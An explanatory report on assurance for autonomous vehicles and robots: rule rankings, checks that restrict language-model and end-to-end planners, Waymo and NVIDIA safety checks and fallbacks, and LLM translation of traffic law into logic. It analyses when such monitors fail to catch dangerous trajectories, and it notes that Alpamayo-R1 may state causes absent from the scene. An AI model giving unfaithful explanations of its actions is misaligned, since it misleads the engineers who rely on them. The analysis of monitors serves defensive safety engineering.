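Choosing the ranking involves a moral judgment when there is an oncoming car in the other lane. Censi and colleagues tested this case by giving their research vehicle's planner false input in which two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving towards the car at 1 metre per second. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake by at most 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed 12.9 metres to stop and could not avoid a collision.

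Censi and colleagues tested a planner against a vehicle driving the wrong way. With a single rule that scored all collisions by impact speed, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more time to brake. When they gave avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault priority over avoiding those that others cause, the planner stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle at a higher speed. They compare this priority to RSS. They argue that engineers should not make such choices alone, and that regulators should set the most important priorities after a public debate.

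A drawback of strictly ranking the rules is that any improvement on a higher rule outweighs any violation of a lower one. If keeping clear of parked cars ranks above staying in lane, the planner will cross the lane boundary to gain the last centimetre of required clearance.

Ranking the rules also makes the planner act on errors in perception. If the detector reports an obstacle that does not exist, the planner follows the rulebook and crosses the solid line to avoid it. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a related problem that was unsolved in 2023. Suppose clearance from pedestrians ranks above clearance from parked vehicles, but the detector is less reliable at recognising pedestrians. If it reports both, it is unclear how far the planner should favour clearance from the pedestrian, whose detection is less certain.

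NuTonomy's software used about 15 rules in 2019. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen priority groups, including rules for rare situations, such as not scaring farm animals. Any two rules that can conflict need to be ranked, and an assurance case would need a reason for each ranking.

### Holding a learned planner to the rules

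A separate program can check each trajectory planned by a neural network against these formulas before the vehicle follows it, so the network itself does not have to process them. The check works as in the motorway example, but uses predicted positions for the other vehicles. Alternatively, the program can restrict the network's choice to actions for which a legal and safe trajectory exists. Mehdipour and colleagues report that researchers had already used verified safe distances in this way for lane changes by planners trained through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Another approach includes the robustness score in the reward, which encourages the planner to obey the rules but does not guarantee that it will.

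Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SanDRA*, restrict a planner that is a language model. The system works as follows:

1. It describes the road, the car and nearby vehicles in words.
2. The language model ranks several pairs of actions, such as "brake" and "follow the lane", from best to worst.
3. The system translates each pair into a temporal-logic formula and joins it to the formalised traffic rules.
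4. It calculates which states the car could reach while satisfying the combined formula and avoiding the predicted positions of other vehicles. If there are none at some moment within the planning period, it rejects the pair.
5. It uses the best remaining pair, or a fail-safe trajectory if none remain.

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, a stationary lorry is 15 metres ahead, and the planning period is 2 seconds. The model's first choice is to keep the speed, which would take the car 20 metres and into the lorry, so the system rejects it. The second choice is to brake. If the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it stops after 6.25 metres, so some permitted states remain and the system accepts braking. If a rule also required the car to stop at a line 5 metres ahead, braking would fail too, and the fail-safe trajectory would have to cross the line to avoid the lorry.

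Lin and colleagues tested SanDRA in open-loop and closed-loop simulations, using both ready-made language models and models they had fine-tuned on recorded driving. They labelled the recordings automatically by checking which action's formula each vehicle satisfied. They report that SanDRA produced provably safe actions even in dense traffic, and that these were also legal where possible. The legal check matters for the fine-tuned models because they may learn the habits of drivers like those who broke the motorway rules.

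The guarantee has two limits. First, the exact set of reachable states is generally too hard to calculate, so the system uses a slightly larger set that contains it. An empty set proves that the action is impermissible, but a non-empty set does not prove that a permitted trajectory exists, so the system also needs a valid final trajectory or the fail-safe plan. Second, Lin and colleagues state that the degree of safety depends on how accurately the system predicts other road users.

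In an assurance case, such a check supports the claim that the vehicle follows no trajectory that breaks the formalised rules, provided the positions and predictions are correct. The claim does not depend on the network's size, as with the wrapper around an RSS planner. But Mehdipour and colleagues found that proofs about planners mostly covered simple safety conditions, such as avoiding collisions, and that methods for more complicated rules were still at an early stage.

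### Language models that translate the law

Writing 200 rules in formal logic by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate the work. TR2MTL, described in *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), uses GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo to turn rules from the StVO and the Vienna Convention into metric temporal logic. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) translates traffic rules into the logic programming language Prolog.

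The clearest accuracy figures come from simpler texts. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) translates task instructions into linear temporal logic and requests human help when its uncertainty is too high. The user chooses a target accuracy, and the system calibrates itself on 200 examples. For targets of 95%, 97% and 99%, manual checks found 94.44%, 96.77% and 99.24% of the formulas correct, respectively. The system requested help in fewer than 0.4% of cases.

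The same rates probably would not apply to traffic rules, because the test instructions resembled the calibration examples, and a statute with exceptions and cross-references is a different kind of text. If they did apply, between 1 and 11 formulas would be wrong in a set of 200 rules.

Accuracy is also harder to define for law. *LTLGuard* (2026), which helps small language models write temporal logic, counts a formula as correct if it is logically equivalent to the expected one. For a traffic rule, someone must first decide what formula to expect, and two careful teams could disagree about how long an exception lasts or what "abruptly" means.

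A wrong formula can look very similar to the right one. If a translator leaves out "P ¬cut_in" from the distance rule, the 3-second exception lasts until 3 seconds after the cut-in ends, instead of 3 seconds after it starts. In the motorway example, this would excuse the violation at second 5, and the drive would pass. A lawyer reading the formula could easily overlook the omission, but would probably notice that a car 8 metres behind another at 100 km/h had passed the check.

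## End-to-end driving models and language-model planners

The traffic rules in the previous section refer to lanes, gaps and speeds, and a program can check them because a perception component supplies those values. Some newer driving systems, called end-to-end systems, have no separate perception component. A single neural network takes in camera images and returns a trajectory, the path the vehicle should follow over the next few seconds. Engineers cannot examine vision and planning separately in such a network, although the TIGARS team's contrast between the two assumes that they can.

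### The braking rule without a distance

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper by the chip maker NVIDIA, describes a model of this kind. The model receives images from several cameras and a record of the car's recent motion. It returns a short text explaining what the car should do, followed by 64 waypoints a tenth of a second apart, each with a position and a heading. It can also express the trajectory as 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature (how sharply the path bends).

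The braking rule, a ≥ v²/(2d), is hard to apply to this model. An engineer can calculate the speed v from the motion record and read the deceleration a from the output, but the distance to the obstacle, d, is neither an input nor an output. The network presumably represents something like d among its internal values, but nobody has identified which ones, and they may change with retraining. A planner that receives a learned vector from a perception network has the same problem, even though the two networks are nominally separate.

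Properties that concern only the car's own motion can still be formally stated for an end-to-end model. A car travelling at speed v along a path of curvature κ needs a sideways acceleration of v²κ. If the tyres can provide up to 5 metres per second squared, the specification is v²κ ≤ 5, so at 20 metres per second the car may not take a curve with a radius below 80 metres. This specification is exact and can be traced to a hazard, skidding. However, a network could satisfy it without ever braking for other road users.

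In principle, engineers could recover d by joining the network to a model of the camera, as researchers did for taxiing aircraft. The specification would then require the network to command enough braking for every image the camera model could produce of an obstacle at distance d. The aircraft proof used images of 128 pixels. A proof of this kind for Alpamayo-R1 is far beyond the tools behind the 2025 verification results described earlier. The model's largest version has 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as VGG-16, the largest image classifier in those results, and it processes images from several cameras at once.

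The braking rule is still useful outside the network, because a simulator records where every obstacle is and a program can check the rule on each simulated drive. NVIDIA's researchers also penalised the model during training for trajectories that would hit surrounding obstacles. Both uses cover only a sample of situations, so they can support an error rate for the vehicle's behaviour but not a guarantee about the next drive.

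Developers may accept this loss because the interface that a specification needs can make the driving worse. For example, a hand-designed list of objects may label an electric scooter rider as a pedestrian, whereas a network that passes on richer information might detect that the rider is moving too fast to be walking. *Alpamayo-R1* argues that training everything together removes hand-designed interfaces and lets developers optimise the whole system.

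One compromise is to specify a separate check on the network's output rather than the network itself. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, a report by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues on an April 2024 seminar, recommended roughly this. The participants thought formal modelling of neural networks was unlikely to become feasible, but noted successful proofs about decision-making and path planning. They suggested using formal methods for monitors and safety wrappers. Waymo and NVIDIA have since published two versions of the idea.

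### Waymo's object list and trajectory check

*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the driverless taxi company Waymo, describes a model that keeps learned vectors and adds a readable interface. One part merges camera, lidar and radar data into vectors and also lists objects and their attributes. A second part, a vision-language model, interprets unusual scenes. A decoder takes the output of both, predicts what other road users will do, and generates trajectories. Developers can still train the whole model end to end through the vectors, and rules can refer to the objects and a structured description of the road.

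According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate layer in the car then checks each trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision.

How much this check adds depends on where it gets its information about the road. Waymo calls the layer independent. But the 2025 account presents the model's own structured outputs as the basis for safety validation while driving, and the decoder that generates the trajectories also produces signals for validating them. If the check relies on these outputs, a single perception failure can mislead both the planner and the check. For a pedestrian in the car's path, there are four possibilities:

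| Does the trajectory avoid the pedestrian? | Is the pedestrian in the object list? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Safe |
| Yes | No | Safe, and the check has nothing to object to |
| No | Yes | The check can stop the trajectory |
| No | No | The check passes a dangerous trajectory |

Suppose the model plans a path through 1 pedestrian in 10,000, and the object list omits 1 in 1,000. If the two failures are unrelated, they coincide, as in the last row, once in 10 million encounters. If half of the dangerous trajectories occur because the shared perception part missed the pedestrian, they coincide about once in 20,000 encounters, and the check stops only about half of the dangerous trajectories. An assurance case therefore needs the share of dangerous trajectories that the check lets through. Neither of Waymo's accounts gives that figure or how often the check intervenes.

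It is also unclear how much of the check could be proved correct. Waymo describes it as "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. Engineers can verify a limit on curvature, which takes a few lines of ordinary code, but a learned judgement that a trajectory "risks a collision" needs its own specification, so the problem of specifying a learned component remains.

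One of Waymo's examples shows that even a perfect object list would not be enough. A vehicle is on fire ahead, but the lanes past it are clear. A trajectory past the fire could satisfy the braking rule, the safe-distance rule and the speed limit. Waymo relies on the vision-language model to suggest another route. Engineers could add a rule about burning vehicles, but they would have to anticipate the hazard, and the perception system would have to recognise the fire.

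Waymo's published evidence concerns the whole vehicle. The company reports a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers, based on well over 100 million driverless miles. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) gives reductions of 82% to 92% for three categories of crash over more than 170 million miles. If the comparison is fair, these figures are direct evidence that the vehicle injures people less often than a human driver would in the same cities, which is a claim near the top of an assurance case. They do not measure how much the trajectory check contributed.

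Even 170 million miles is too few to show that the fatal accident rate is as low as that of human drivers. If none of those miles had involved a fatal accident, they would show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 18 per billion miles. Rushby estimates the rate for human-driven cars in the United States at slightly more than 10 per billion miles.

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that the standards Waymo wants others to adopt also favour Waymo, whose rivals Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end systems. Waymo has more relevant experience than almost anyone, but its post includes no test results that would let an outsider check the comparison.

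### NVIDIA's second driving stack

NVIDIA runs its end-to-end model, Alpamayo, alongside a complete conventional driving system. In Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026* (2026), a transcript of the company's January presentation, chief executive Jensen Huang says the second, "fully traceable" system is there because nobody can know that Alpamayo is perfectly safe "until you drive it forever". A "policy and safety evaluator" lets Alpamayo drive when it has high confidence that the model can handle the situation safely, and otherwise switches to the conventional system.

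An NVIDIA product brief (2025) includes a diagram of the same arrangement, in which the car's controls receive either a validated end-to-end plan or a fallback plan. In its 2026 description of its Halos safety software, NVIDIA adds that the guardrails are deterministic, rule-based functions with their own perception of the surroundings.

That perception module makes the distance d available again, so engineers can write the braking rule, but the rule then depends on another vision system. According to NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report*, the perception module in the company's conventional software combines deep learning with traditional signal processing, and the software as a whole runs more than 20 neural networks. "Traceable" means that engineers can follow how a detection led to a decision. If the system never detected the pedestrian, they can trace that failure afterwards, but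 the braking rule could not have prevented it.

Separate perception has an advantage over a shared object list because two systems with different networks are less likely to miss the same person. They may still fail together in heavy spray or low sun, so engineers would have to measure how often both fail at once, as with Mobileye's two sensing systems.

The switch also has to happen early enough. If the car is travelling at 15 metres per second, and the conventional system takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 21.6 metres to stop. If the evaluator's confidence in Alpamayo drops only when an obstacle is 18 metres away, the conventional system takes over but the car still hits the obstacle at about 7.5 metres per second. Hasuo's wrapper for RSS switches at a provably sufficient gap, whereas Huang describes a switch based on confidence,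 which can be high even when a network's output is wrong. NVIDIA's diagram includes both uncertainty and guardrails, so the actual system may also use distance, but an assurance case would have to state the switching condition.

In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Kani reports that the Mercedes-Benz CLA, which uses the two systems, was the best performer of 2025 in tests by Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme. Kani also lists certificates for the operating system and development processes, and an independent assessment of the driving software against United Nations requirements for complex electronic systems. NVIDIA's published evidence is relevant to claims about crash protection, driver assistance and the company's engineering, but the company does not present it as a test of whether the evaluator switches when it should.

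The CLA is also a Level 2 car, according to NVIDIA, so a human driver has to supervise it. A driverless taxi would not have this additional safeguard.

| | Waymo | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| What is checked | Each trajectory, against physical limits and traffic laws | The end-to-end plan, using guardrails and a judgement of confidence |
| Source of information about the road | Apparently outputs of the driving model itself | A separate perception system, which also uses neural networks |
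| Published evidence | Crash rates for the whole vehicle | Safety ratings, certificates and an independent assessment |
| Asserted without figures | The check is independent and stops dangerous trajectories | The evaluator switches to the conventional system when necessary |

### Checking the model's explanation

A specification can also cover the text that Alpamayo-R1 writes before choosing a trajectory. NVIDIA's researchers trained the model to write a driving decision and the things in the scene that caused it, such as slowing down for a pedestrian who is about to cross. A program can compare the stated decision with the trajectory.

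During training, the researchers used such a comparison as a reward. Their program converted the trajectory into simple actions, such as braking or steering left, and extracted the intended actions from the text. The model received 1 if the two sets of actions matched in both the forward and sideways directions, and 0 if they did not or if the program could not interpret the text. This match is an exact property that a monitor could also check on the road. The researchers report that this stage of training improved consistency between text and action by 37%.

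But the property relates two outputs of the same network, the text and the trajectory. If the model overlooks a pedestrian, writes that the road is clear and keeps its speed, the two still match. *Alpamayo-R1* acknowledges that a model trained only to imitate examples may invent causes that are not in the scene. To discourage this, the researchers had another AI model grade the explanations against reference texts, and the grades improved by 45%. An assurance case that relied on those grades would need evidence that the grading model is reliable.

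The driving results are relative too. In simulation, the model left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters than a version that produced only trajectories. A developer can use these figures to choose between the two models, but an assurance case needs the absolute rates. In difficult situations, the average distance from a recorded human driver's path over six seconds fell from 0.99 to 0.87 metres. However, this measure counts only the closest of six trajectories, so the other five could lead to a collision without affecting the score.

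NVIDIA has since given these explanations a larger role with the release of a newer model, Alpamayo 2 Super. According to NVIDIA, developers can use them to work out whether a failure came from perception, reasoning or the choice of action, and they feed into the company's safety-validation work. To use an explanation as evidence, engineers would have to show that the stated cause influenced the trajectory. If the stated cause is a pedestrian, for example, they could remove the pedestrian from a simulated scene and check whether the car still slows down.

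### Robots that plan in words

A language model can also plan for a household robot by turning a request such as "make dinner" into a list of actions. Each action has a name, so this planner is easier to constrain than one that outputs steering commands. In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang and colleagues (2023) proposed using linear temporal logic to enforce constraints on robots driven by language models. This logic describes the order of events without measuring time.

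Take the rule "after touching raw chicken, do not touch the salad until you have washed your gripper". In linear temporal logic, with G for "always" and U for "until", it becomes:

G ( chicken ⇒ ( ¬salad U wash ) )

A program can enforce the ban on touching the salad by remembering one fact, whether the gripper needs washing:

| Action proposed by the language model | Gripper before the action | Decision |
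|---|---|---|
| Pick up the chicken | Clean | Allow |
| Put the chicken in the oven | Needs washing | Allow |
| Pick up the salad bowl | Needs washing | Reject |
| Wash the gripper | Needs washing | Allow |
| Pick up the salad bowl | Clean | Allow |

The program has only two states, so engineers can prove that it never allows a forbidden sequence, regardless of how long the plan is or which language model wrote it. SanDRA, the 2025 system described in the previous section, is a more elaborate version for driving.

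The proof leaves two steps to verify. The first is the translation from plain language. In standard temporal logic, "until" requires the second event to happen eventually. A robot that puts the chicken in the oven and then stops for the night without washing violates the formula, although the salad is safe. Only the person who wrote the rule can say whether they wanted the robot to wash anyway, and they probably can't read the formula. A practical solution is for software to find a short plan, such as this one, that one possible translation allows and another forbids, and ask the person whether to allow it.

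These checks matter more as the number of rules grows. If errors were independent, a household with 20 rules would have about a 14% chance of at least one wrong formula, even at the best accuracy reported for ConformalNL2LTL.

The second step is labelling the objects. In the formula, "chicken" is true when the robot touches raw chicken, but the program relies on labels from the vision component. If the chicken is labelled as tofu, the program still treats the gripper as clean and lets the robot pick up the salad. A simulator can supply the correct labels, so a success rate measured with those labels leaves out this kind of failure. For a real kitchen, the vision component's error rate needs to be measured separately, on the foods and packaging used there.

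Engineers can reduce the dependence on labels by making the rule stricter. The robot could wash after touching any food that it does not confidently recognise as safe. This would cause a lot of unnecessary washing, much as a car that stops for every obstacle makes unnecessary stops. The stricter rule does not help if the robot confidently mistakes chicken for tofu.

### An assurance case without a component specification

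UL 4600, the *Standard for Safety Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, does not depend on a particular design. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes it as a non-prescriptive framework that emphasises evidence-based safety arguments, including those about fallback performance and transparency. The developer of an end-to-end model can therefore base the safety argument on the vehicle's behaviour instead of a formal specification of the network. For the Waymo and NVIDIA designs, evidence about fallback performance would include how often the check or the switch fails, but neither company's account gives this figure.

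Researchers have started to develop reusable safety arguments for such models. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) does so for vision-language-action models, which combine images, language and driving, with SimLingo as its example.

There is good reason to argue safety at the level of the vehicle. An observed reduction in injuries is closer to what the public wants from a driverless car than a proof about one of its components. Participants in Troubitsyna and colleagues' seminar regarded safety as a property of a system and called a "safety metric" for a machine-learning component a contradiction. The ACAS Xu networks support this view, since proofs of their component-level properties did not prevent collisions.

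The system keeps changing, which makes it difficult to accumulate enough miles on any one version. Waymo describes a continuous cycle in which it finds weaknesses, retrains its models and tests them again. If its fleet drives 4 million miles a week, it would need almost three years to drive the 600 million miles that Rushby's target for fatal accidents requires, and the model would have changed many times by then.

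Waymo fills the gap with simulation, and it has published the criteria it uses to decide whether a system is ready (Waymo, 2025). It also has an AI "Critic" that looks for bad driving, so that the driving model does not evaluate itself. However, the driving model, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same Waymo Foundation Model. If that model has never learned to recognise some hazard, the simulator may not generate it and the Critic may not detect it. The company also uses human experts and passenger feedback, which are more independent. An assurance case would have to show how many of the driving model's serious mistakes the Critic misses but the experts and passengers catch.

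A separately specified check can keep some safety evidence valid when developers retrain an end-to-end model. If engineers have proved that a conventional fallback stops the car in time, given a correct distance, that proof still holds after retraining. Measurements of how often the fallback's perception misses an obstacle also remain valid, as long as that perception stays the same and the new model does not take the car into different conditions. Engineers do have to measure again how often the two systems fail together. If the check gets its object list from the retrained model, they also have to remeasure the errors in that list.
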